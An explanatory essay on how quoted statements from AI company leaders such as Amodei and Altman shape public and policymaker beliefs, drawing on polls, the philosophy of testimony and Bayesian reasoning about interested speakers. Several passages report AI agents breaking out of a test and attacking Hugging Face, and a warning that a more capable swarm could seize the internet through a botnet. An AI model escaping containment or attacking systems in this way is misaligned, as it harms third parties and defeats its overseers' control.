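# How quoted statements from AI company leaders shape what the public and policymakers believe

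## What counts as a quoted claim from an AI leader, and how could it change a belief?

The people who run AI companies talk in public about when AI will match or pass human abilities, which jobs it will take over, and how dangerous it could become. News outlets quote them, often in headlines, and the quotations reach many people who will never read a research paper on these questions. Two of the most quoted speakers in 2026 are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. How far their statements change what the public and policymakers believe is a question about psychology and media, separate from how far they should, which is a question about evidence. The second question is hard to answer because the speakers know a great deal about AI and also stand to gain from what people believe about it.

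In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults conducted in autumn, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Amodei and Altman had voiced much the same worry that month. Many people may accept warnings from speakers they distrust, or they may have got the worry somewhere else. Respondents may also take "trust" to mean something other than believing what a person says.

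Here, an AI leader is the chief executive, founder or research head of a company that builds advanced AI. A quoted claim is a statement attributed to that person in a news report, headline, clip or post, either word for word or in paraphrase. Philosophers call such a claim testimony when a listener takes it as a reason to believe its content. This definition excludes some of the most striking statements of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon ran neither company and was reporting other people's beliefs.

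Pollsters and journalists define "AI leader" differently. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* grouped Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir with Altman. A CNBC poll of 18- to 34-year-olds, which TechSpot reported, asked about nine tech leaders by name, and at least 65% of respondents distrusted each of them. Quinnipiac asked about "the leaders of AI companies" in general, so respondents could have had Altman, Elon Musk or no specific person in mind.

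### Forecasts, warnings, reassurances and calls for policy

A forecast names an outcome and, if it is useful, a date. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on his website, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. In 2036, anyone will be able to check whether those diseases have been cured. But the word "could" makes the forecast hard to disprove, because even if they haven't been, it may still be true that AI could have cured them.

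A warning names an outcome the speaker wants to prevent, usually with a condition attached. The same essay contains one about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, just as prone to pursue unintended aims, could within 6–12 months take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Warnings like this are hard to score afterwards, because if companies heed it and nothing happens, an observer in late 2027 will struggle to tell whether it was a good warning or a false alarm.

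A reassurance is a claim that some harm is unlikely, or smaller than people fear. In late May 2026 Altman said AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). Three weeks later Schwartz (2026), in *I'm delighted to be wrong about this*, described Altman as now thinking people may be harder to replace than expected. A statement like that lowers the listener's estimate of the harm and implies that the speaker's earlier fear was mistaken.

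Some quoted claims are calls for policy. In his 10 June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Such a call can change beliefs about facts even though it isn't a prediction, because listeners wonder why the head of a company would want this. Some may conclude that the danger must be real. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that others would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

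Speakers often mix these kinds of claim. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation and added that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Altman's statements that year are harder to follow. After the reassurance in May, Altman suggested in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that in August Altman criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses. In September Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. These positions may well be consistent, but people who hear only one of them will form different ideas of what Altman thinks, depending on which one they hear.

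Different kinds of quoted claim also bear on different beliefs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% gave that answer. Someone can hold that view about pace because of data centers or a threatened trucking job, without accepting any company head's timeline.

### Priors, updates and the speaker's name

A prior belief is how likely a person thinks something is before getting new information, and an update is the change afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks mass unemployment from AI within ten years has a 10% chance, then raises that to 15% after seeing a quotation from an AI leader. The prior is 10% and the update is five percentage points. Another reader may have been at 15% before seeing the quotation and stayed there. A pollster who called both readers the next day would record 15% for each, and couldn't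 tell from those answers whose belief had changed.

How much a quoted statement should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. In practice, the size of the change depends partly on source credibility, which is how expert and how honest the audience thinks the speaker is. An audience may rate a speaker differently on the two. For example, someone may think that Altman knows more about AI than almost anybody but also that he shades what he says to suit OpenAI.

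Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania divide public perceptions of scientists into five factors: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. They found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists. This result applies only loosely to company heads, who are a different group, but the distinctions help explain the CNBC poll. The pollsters asked whether people trusted tech leaders to act responsibly on AI, which is closer to prudence than to truthfulness, so a respondent could answer "no" and still believe every warning those leaders have issued. Worry about AI may even cause the distrust, because anyone who thinks AI could kill people has a reason to think badly of those building it.

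A source cue is information about who is speaking, which a listener uses as a shortcut for judging what the speaker says. For example, "Anthropic CEO" in front of a quotation about botnets lets readers judge the claim without assessing botnets themselves. The title can make the claim more or less believable, depending on whether readers see the CEO as an insider who has seen the systems or as someone with something to sell.

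### From a statement to a changed belief

Before a leader's claim can change a stranger's belief, someone has to report it, and the stranger has to notice it, connect it with a speaker, weigh it, and remember it. The September warning about a swarm of agents is a good example of these steps because the original and the news version are both public.

Amodei made the claim in a long essay full of qualifications. An AFP and Reuters story, published as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, carried it to a wider audience the next morning. The reporters kept the hedge ("it's my worry") and the estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They left out the botnet, the forecast about curing diseases, and the explanation that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. They also left out the passage in which Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack had hurt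 no one and specified that the dangerous swarm would be a more capable one. The story describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face immediately before the line that "such a swarm" could take over the internet, so a reader will naturally picture agents like the ones that already exist. These changes are ordinary news editing, not misquotation, but they made the warning starker than the one Amodei wrote.

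Reporters also add their own cues. When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered an earlier Amodei essay in January, the reporters themselves called a passage about the trillions of dollars at stake his "bleakest".

People then have to notice the claim, and this step shrinks its effect on the whole population more than any other. If a claim moves the people who notice it by ten points, and one adult in five notices it, the national average moves by two. A poll of 2,000 people has a sampling error of about two points either way, so a change between two such polls has to reach about three points before it can be distinguished from chance. A claim could therefore have a large effect on the people who notice it without producing a detectable change in national polls.

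Attribution matters because readers judge a claim partly by the credibility of its source, but they can easily confuse who said what. Within a day of the essay, Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, had written "Dario is right", and Altman had agreed too. The same news story quoted Coxon. A casual reader might remember all of this as "the AI companies say it could kill us". Agreement among competitors may also look like independent confirmation, although they all run AI companies and share some interests.

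A reader who does connect the claim with its speaker can weigh it. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the leaders have to gain, and pointed to political goals before the midterm elections and to planned stock market listings. Axios had earlier reported two readings of such warnings. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, called them part fundraising, part self-justification and "probably a little part ego", while Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, said some executives think the concern is genuine. The same words fit both readings, so which one a listener accepts depends largely on their prior opinion of the speaker.

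Finally, memory matters because pollsters often reach people days or weeks after the news, when they may remember the danger but have forgotten who described it. Distrust of the speaker can weaken a claim's effect only while people remember who made it. This could be one reason that many people both distrust AI leaders and worry about AI, though none of the autumn polls tested it.

### Other places the belief could come from

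AI leaders compete with other sources, some of which push in the same direction. Surveys of AI researchers gather the views of many people, most of whom newspapers are unlikely to quote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI experts and the general public have very different expectations for AI's future in employment, the economy and healthcare, so the public has not simply absorbed what experts think.

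Independent experts have relevant knowledge and no large financial or career stake in the AI companies. Academics are the usual example, but a former employee may qualify if no such stake remains. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a University of California, Berkeley lab, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military systems that kill people. She disagrees with the AI leaders about priorities, and a headline about whether AI is "dangerous" would not show this.

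Many people follow politicians' cues on subjects they know little about. President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". People also form beliefs about AI by using it themselves. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". A person whose chatbot has just botched a simple request has some reason to doubt a forecast of superhuman machines, and needs testimony or other evidence to see the trajectory.

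The effect of a quoted claim is hardest to separate from the effect of news about incidents. Amodei gave two reasons for writing the September essay: the Hugging Face attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The essay therefore came out soon after the attack and also described it. Someone who became more worried that month might have reacted to the attack, to Amodei, or to his account of the attack. Anyone who compares opinion before and after the essay and attributes the whole difference to Amodei will also be counting the effect of the attack.

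### What experiments, poll series and single polls can show

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% distrust AI leaders and 73% worry about survival, so at least 47% of the sample must do both. That is nearly two thirds of the distrustful, so the worry is not confined to people who trust AI leaders. But the poll doesn't show what caused the worry. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) concluded from a Politico poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity and only 26% called the leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. People could give both answers without having believed anything an AI leader said. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but it doesn't show whether AI leaders caused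 that worry either.

A poll series, in which pollsters put the same question to new samples at intervals, can help rule out causes by their timing. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reported in August that skepticism about AI had crossed a symbolic threshold in a Pew Research Center poll, so an essay from September cannot have caused that. Amodei's warnings from January and June could have, as could anything else that happened in those months. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favorable toward AI after two years of improving attitudes, but its readings were a year apart, too far to link the change to a particular month or speech. The poll question also has to match the claim. The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, but that is little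 evidence about the effect of warnings about human survival.

To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers need a randomised experiment. They take one sentence, such as the warning about the swarm, and randomly assign people to see it attributed to a company head, see it attributed to an independent expert, or see no message. The groups then differ on average only in what they read. The difference in belief between the company-head group and the expert group is the effect of the source cue. The difference between the company-head group and the no-message group is the combined effect of the claim and the speaker, which is closer to what most arguments about AI leaders' influence are about.

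Such an experiment gives clearer results because it skips steps. The researchers show the claim to people who might never have noticed it, display the speaker's name prominently, and usually measure belief minutes later, before participants have had time to forget. Some participants will already have encountered the real claim, and for them the experiment measures only the effect of one more exposure. Experiments that directly compare the same AI claim attributed to a company head and to an independent expert appear to be rare. Most experimental evidence on source credibility concerns other speakers and subjects. The polls above cover AI leaders directly but cannot separate their influence from that of everything else in the news.

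## When should a listener believe an expert who has a stake?

Newspaper readers who see Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents can't inspect the models that prompted it, and most couldn't interpret the test results if Anthropic shared them. They can only decide how much weight to give Amodei's word. Philosophers have argued about this kind of decision since the eighteenth century, but they had witnesses, teachers and scientists in mind, so their conclusions apply to the heads of AI companies only where the situations are alike.

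### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume argues in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that trust in other people's reports has to come from experience. We believe witnesses because we have usually found that their reports match the facts, so our trust should vary with how reliable that kind of report has been. Hume says a listener should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, "have an interest in what they affirm", hesitate, or insist too hard.

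Unusual claims need stronger testimony. Hume's example is an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true. A chatbot user who doubts forecasts of superhuman machines is in a similar position, and could be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), rejected Hume's view that trust in what others say comes from experience. Children believe nearly everything they are told, and experience teaches them when to hold back. If Hume were right, trust would be weakest in children and grow with experience. Reid concluded that people are born with a disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. Without it, he argued, most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of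 what they hear.

Modern philosophers call Hume's position reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence. C. A. J. Coady opposed it in a 1992 book on testimony. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) summarises the worry behind Coady's position, which is that nobody seems to have checked enough reports in person to establish that testimony is generally reliable. Goldman is not fully convinced, because a young child can often see the cat or toy that an adult is talking about, and so can check many early reports.

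Elizabeth Fricker defends a form of reductionism about testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of the main motives for reductionism is a fear of gullibility. Jennifer Lackey takes a position between reductionism and non-reductionism, requiring both that the listener have some positive reason to trust and that the speaker's statement be reliable. In her best-known example, pupils learn the truth about evolution from a teacher who teaches it accurately but privately believes in creationism. The teacher's statements are reliable though insincere, and a sincere statement can easily be wrong. Sincerity therefore doesn't settle whether AI leaders' warnings are reliable, though people who argue about whether the leaders "really believe" them often assume it does.

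*Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) points out that both camps accept testimony as an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it works. For AI leaders, the disagreement matters less than it first seems. Reid says the best testimony comes from many trustworthy witnesses who have nothing personally at stake and could not have agreed on their story beforehand, which is close to the reverse of Hume's list of suspicious circumstances. A default in favour of belief can also give way to what a listener learns later. Goldman imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem believable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A financial stake is a weaker reason for doubt than a blindfold, but both camps would count it as one. The default also cannot help someone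 who hears Amodei warn of danger and President Trump call such talk a hoax, because it would favour believing both.

### What a speaker vouches for

Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that telling someone something differs from supplying evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, but a person who tells a friend that it is freezing outside also takes responsibility for the statement's truth and offers that responsibility as a reason to believe it. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* makes a related distinction between telling someone something and merely asserting it in their presence.

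If Moran is right, it matters exactly what an AI leader has vouched for. In the forecast about curing diseases, Amodei vouched only that the cures were possible, so a reader who now expects them by 2036 believes something he never vouched for. Similarly, when he says "it's my worry" in the passage about the swarm, he vouches for having the worry and little else.

Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, objects that a speaker's assurance is weak support by itself, because a listener may not be able to tell what even a sincere speaker is committed to. The objection seems stronger for public figures than for friends. A friend who gives directions knows that the listener can complain if the directions are wrong. Few newspaper readers will ever be able to hold a chief executive to a forecast.

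### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that laypeople usually lack those reasons but thinks they can have other reasons to trust the expert. A patient who can't follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis may still have good grounds for thinking the doctor reasons well. When two experts disagree, a layperson can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other assessments by qualified people, their interests and biases, and their track records.

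An expert's arguments give listeners only limited help in deciding whether to believe the expert. Goldman separates the statements in an argument that only experts can check from those that anyone can. Any reader can look up the attack on Hugging Face mentioned in the September essay. But few can assess whether a more capable swarm could soon take over the internet, because that depends on judgements about network security and how future models will behave. Readers can still watch how the two sides argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman counts this as a sign of superior expertise, though not proof. Quick, polished answers are a weaker sign, because coaching can also produce them and company heads get plenty of practice.

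Credentials are tied to a subject. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. The prize is excellent evidence that he understands AI research, but weak evidence that he understands labour markets. No profession trains or certifies anyone to predict when AI will match people and what will happen next, which are the subjects of the most quoted claims. The billions that investors have put into a company aren't a credential for its founder's forecasts either, because investors are betting on profits, and a company can make money even if those forecasts are wrong.

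Goldman takes the common-sense view that if one expert has a clear reason to shade the truth and another has none, a listener who knows of no other difference between them should trust the second more. A stake can distort what an expert sincerely believes as well as tempt them to lie. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the sponsors caused the difference, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. The evidence also concerns pharmaceutical research rather than AI leaders, whose public claims about the future usually face fewer checks than a journal article.

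Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders find it hard to detect. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their findings to people outside the field. In AI, this bias could extend well beyond chief executives. An academic who owns no stock may still depend on grants that grow when the public thinks AI is important, so independence here is a matter of degree.

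Goldman argues that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but on that date anyone in the right town can see whether it happens. Repeated success is most impressive when the question has many possible answers, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. A yes-or-no forecast is easier to get right by luck. There is separate evidence on whether AI leaders have forecast better than other people.

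Their record as builders is easier to judge. Anyone who has used Claude or ChatGPT has seen that the companies can make such systems, but that is not a reason to trust their predictions about society as much. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. This can't be true of all expertise, since engineers reliably design planes that fly. But a forecast about employment in 2035 looks more like the uncertain judgements Mizrahi has in mind than like engineering.

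### Anderson's more optimistic test

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman about laypeople's ability to judge experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she sets out criteria for judging scientists and describes applying them to global warming as easy for anyone with an ordinary education and web access. A layperson considers a speaker's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility (roughly, whether the speaker responds to criticism), and then whether trustworthy experts agree.

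Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, to the leaders of the field, who may hold major prizes. Hassabis would rank near the top for machine learning, but for a forecast about jobs he would rank as an outside scientist, well below a labour economist.

AI leaders do worse on the other criteria. On this test, taking money from people who want the public to believe a claim counts against a scientist's honesty, and a company head usually has such a stake directly. Signs of irresponsibility include announcing findings to the press before colleagues have seen them, refusing to share data without good reason, and repeating a claim without answering objections to it. Amodei published his warning on his own website, which is normal for a policy essay but would look bad for a research result. A company may have good commercial or security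 reasons to keep a model's test results private, but outsiders still can't check those results.

Anderson advises laypeople to accept an expert consensus, even if a handful of experts dissent, and to suspend judgement until there is one. This advice suits climate change because the field already had surveys of researchers and reports from national academies. There is no comparable consensus about when AI will surpass people or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Readers may also struggle to find out whether a consensus exists, because they have to locate the surveys and judge whether they sampled the right people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts disagree.

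Suspending judgement also doesn't much help a legislator with a bill to vote on or a student choosing a career. They need to know roughly how likely the claim is, and how much an AI leader's statement should change their estimate.

### The arithmetic of an interested speaker

Probability theory gives a rule for this. The probability that a claim is true, given that a speaker has made it, equals the prior probability of the claim, times the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the overall probability that the speaker would make it. The same formula gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing the first result by the second cancels the overall probability and leaves a simple rule:

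posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 4 turns those odds into 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

The reader in the earlier example initially puts the chance of mass unemployment from AI at 10%, then hears a speaker assert that it will happen. The table shows how likely the reader should then think it is, depending on the speaker. The probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for any AI leader.

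| Speaker | Chance of making the claim if it is true | Chance of making it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | about 31% |
| Interested in having people believe it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Speaking against interest | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 53% |

If 100 of 1,000 such claims are true, the disinterested speaker would assert 80 of the true ones and 180 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of 260 assertions, or about 31%, would be right. The interested speaker would assert 90 true claims and 540 false ones, so 90 of 630, or about 14%, would be right. The interested speaker is more likely to assert a claim that is true, but the assertion is weaker evidence because this speaker would often make it even if the claim were false.

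If 10% of a set of claims are true, and someone speaking against interest would assert 30 of the true claims and 27 of the false ones, then a claim that person asserts has a 30 in 57 chance of being true, or just over one half. From a 10% prior, a claim becomes more likely than not only if the speaker is more than nine times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one, and here the speaker is ten times as likely. This fits Hume's maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Whether a company head's warning about AI counts as speaking against interest is open to dispute, and the answer greatly affects the arithmetic.

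If a speaker would make the claim just as readily whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%. The statement counts against the claim only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when it is false. This could happen, for example, if a company whose research had stalled made bolder promises to keep its investors. But a reader would need some reason to think so, and a stake alone is not enough. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that a claim must be false because a chief executive is promoting the product.

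A reader who learns about a speaker's stake late may seem to disbelieve the claim when they are only discounting it. If they first took the speaker for a neutral academic, they would have moved from 10% to 31%. On learning that the speaker runs an AI company, they should fall back to 14%. That 17-point drop corrects the earlier update and leaves them slightly above the starting 10%.

When a speaker has a stake, their silence can be more informative than their claim. With the invented numbers, the speaker stays silent 10% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. If a reader knows that the speaker was asked and declined to make the claim, the reader's estimate that it is true should fall from 10% to about 3%. Journalists rarely write headlines about what a chief executive didn't say, so the public mostly misses this evidence.

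### When several leaders agree

Suppose four speakers with a stake make the same claim. If each judges independently, the reader multiplies the likelihood ratios: 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5.1, which raises a 10% prior to about 36%. If three of them are only repeating the first, the reader should stay at about 14%, as if only one had spoken.

Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes to show why a second person's agreement may add no evidence. The weight of that agreement depends on how much more likely the second person is to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so this ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right. Agreement adds weight only if the second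 person is at least somewhat able to tell when the first is wrong.

Most real cases fall in between. If each of the three later speakers contributes a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 2.6 and belief rises to about 22%.

The September calls to slow down are a good test case. Musk's "Dario is right" reads like an endorsement of someone else's judgement. Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary slowdown in July, before the essay, so his agreement may not have been just an echo, even though it came within a day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also OpenAI's, so Altman presumably knew things about the attack that Amodei did not. According to Goldman, a second opinion can carry weight if the person has separate evidence or has examined the first person's reasons for flaws. Either may be true of Altman, but a reader can't tell from one line of agreement.

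Shared evidence is a reason to count the four speakers as fewer than four independent sources. AI leaders read much of the same research and hire from each other's companies. If they all extend the same trend line, they will all be wrong when the trend breaks. A shared stake is another reason. In a boom, when every company is raising money, all four may be tempted to make the same false claim at the same time, and multiplying their ratios would then overstate the evidence. But each company also sees results from its own models that its rivals don't, and agreement based on those results is stronger evidence.

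A listener should discount AI leaders' agreement about timelines more than their agreement about, say, a flaw in one company's safety tests. Agreement between rivals should be more credible when they would gain from exposing each other's errors. Similarly, Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume scientists to be partly independent because they expect scientists to criticise one another. But AI companies compete over whose model is best or safest. They have little reason to contradict a rival who says that AI in general is powerful and will arrive soon, since that may help all of them raise money. Leaders are also tempted to copy each other's timelines, because a leader who gives a later date than everyone else may seem to be running a slower company.

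The same caution applies to independent experts. If ten professors base their opinions on the same survey, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the survey itself. When experts disagree, Goldman advises against just counting how many are on each side, because a smaller group can deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

### The case for deferring to insiders

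AI leaders see models before release, an advantage that even the best-informed outsider lacks. They can know what a system did in testing last week and how much of the company's own research it now carries out. In a footnote to the story of the prince, Hume says that people in Sumatra have always seen liquid water but have never seen water in Moscow in winter, so they can't be sure what happens to it there. An AI leader speaking to someone who has used only the public chatbots is a little like a traveller back from Moscow speaking to a Sumatran.

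The argument for believing insiders is strongest when they describe what current models can do. Amodei said that one reason for the September essay was that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's staff could observe this directly, while outsiders could see only part of it, so it would be foolish to ignore his account because he owns shares in the company. The argument is weaker for claims about things insiders haven't seen. Cures for disease also depend on biology and clinical trials, and job losses also depend on what employers do. Insiders also lose some of their advantage once the public can use the models, so their knowledge should count for more in a forecast about next year than in one about 2036.

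Knowing more also adds little to a speaker's credibility if the speaker would often make the claim when it is false. Suppose an insider knows for certain whether the claim is true and always makes it when it is. If this person would also make it 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7. The reader's belief then rises from 10% to about 16%, compared with 14% for the ordinary interested speaker in the table. If the same insider would make the false claim only 10% of the time, belief rises to about 53%. Whether a reader should defer to insiders therefore depends mostly on whether they would keep quiet if the claim were false.

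An insider's false claim would probably be exposed in some cases. If a chief executive says that a model due out next month can do a certain task, customers will soon try it, and employees who know the claim is false may say so. Coxon's resignation message, written by someone who had left both companies, said that the builders really are afraid. This makes it less likely that the leaders are inventing the danger to sell products, although sincere builders could still be wrong about it. Little would stop an insider from making a false forecast about the distant future when there is no clear way to test it.

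Companies can reduce the problem by letting independent experts test unreleased models and publish what they find. These testers would have much of the evidence that insiders have, but a much smaller stake. They might still have some stake, because testers who want access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

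## What do quotation and confidence add to a claim?

Independent testers can balance what company heads say about their own models only if reporters quote the testers. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six UK news outlets in 2018 and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, puts industry's share at 33% of unique sources, almost twice that of academia. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

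Some of the academics weren't independent either. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in each of the UK and the US, up to September 2019. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Company press offices may have got them into the news, or companies may have hired people who were already well known. In interviews, journalists said they go back to people who have given them good quotes, and some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. An AI leader who gives one striking interview can therefore end up in many stories.

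Coverage since the launch of ChatGPT looks more balanced, at least in Germany. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles published in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers they counted, 30% came from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics. Musk and Altman were among the few people quoted in several articles, but together they made up only about 5% of speakers. That figure probably understates their reach, because a headline counts the same as a remark in the last paragraph.

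Lüders and colleagues also sorted speakers by what they knew. Of the 730 with some relevant expertise, 41% knew how to build AI applications, and 20% studied how the technology works. Readers therefore heard from about twice as many people who could build AI applications as people who could explain and assess them. These percentages are approximate because two coders applying the same rules sometimes disagreed about a speaker's category.

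*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal focused their coverage of generative AI mostly on its effects on society and the economy, subjects outside most company heads' expertise.

### Quotation marks

In experiments published in 1993 and 1998, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann tested whether direct quotation affects readers more than paraphrase. They gave students versions of a news report that quoted or paraphrased the people in it. When the report quoted one side of an issue and only paraphrased the other, readers' views moved towards the quoted side. Gibson and two other colleagues reported in 2001 that pull quotes, the short extracts that editors print in large type, also shape how readers see a story. A quotation in a headline works in much the same way, since it makes one speaker's words the most prominent thing on the page.

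In a 1998 study, S. Shyam Sundar had 48 students read online news stories with and without quoted sources. They rated the stories with quotations as more credible and better written, but they didn't like them more. The study didn't compare quotations with paraphrases of the same statements, so it doesn't show whether quoting a source has more effect than paraphrasing one.

These experiments are better evidence that quotation has an effect than of how large it is. The participants were students who answered questions soon after reading. The speakers in Gibson and Zillmann's reports were mostly ordinary people describing their own experience, and vivid wording may matter more in such accounts than in a chief executive's forecast. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison using statements from AI leaders.

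If Moran is right that a speaker takes responsibility for what they say, readers also have a reason to treat a direct quotation differently from a paraphrase. With a paraphrase, they can't tell which parts the speaker would stand behind and which the reporter supplied. Readers face this problem with Amodei's most famous forecast about jobs.

### The May 2025 jobs forecast

On 28 May 2025 Axios published an interview with Amodei under the headline "Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath". Its best-known sentence is a paraphrase: AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The reporters attributed this to him with "Amodei told us", so readers can't tell whether "could" was his word or theirs. The reporters did choose the word "bloodbath".

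The sentence is less precise than it looks. The one-to-five-year timeframe might apply to both the job losses and the unemployment, or only to the unemployment. The 10–20% range describes how high unemployment could get, but the sentence includes no estimate of how likely that is. Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs is also far fewer than half of all white-collar jobs.

Some of the words that Axios quoted directly are more confident than its paraphrase. Amodei said that most workers "are unaware that this is about to happen". He said of companies using AI to do jobs instead of helping people do them, "It's going to happen in a small amount of time". He also said that people could still steer the technology if they acted now, and he described a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. The reporters called this "one very possible scenario".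 An editor who later replaced "could" with "will" therefore changed the paraphrase, but Amodei's own words gave some support for the change.

Fortune's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) reported the forecast the same day. The next day Amodei repeated his warning to CNN, which published a main story by Duffy and a video clip (CNN, 2025). Less careful versions include SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025), Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO claims AI will cause mass unemployment in the next 5 years* and The Post Millennial's *Anthropic CEO says AI could wipe out HALF of entry-level white-collar jobs*. Fortune (2025) mentioned the forecast again a week later.

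| Report | How certain | Jobs lost | Unemployment | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, original article | could | half of entry-level white-collar jobs | to 10–20% | next one to five years |
| Morris, summary | could | roughly half of them | as high as 20% | within five years |
| Duffy, article | could | half of them | as much as 20% | next one to five years |
| CNN, video headline | could | all of them | no figure | no date |
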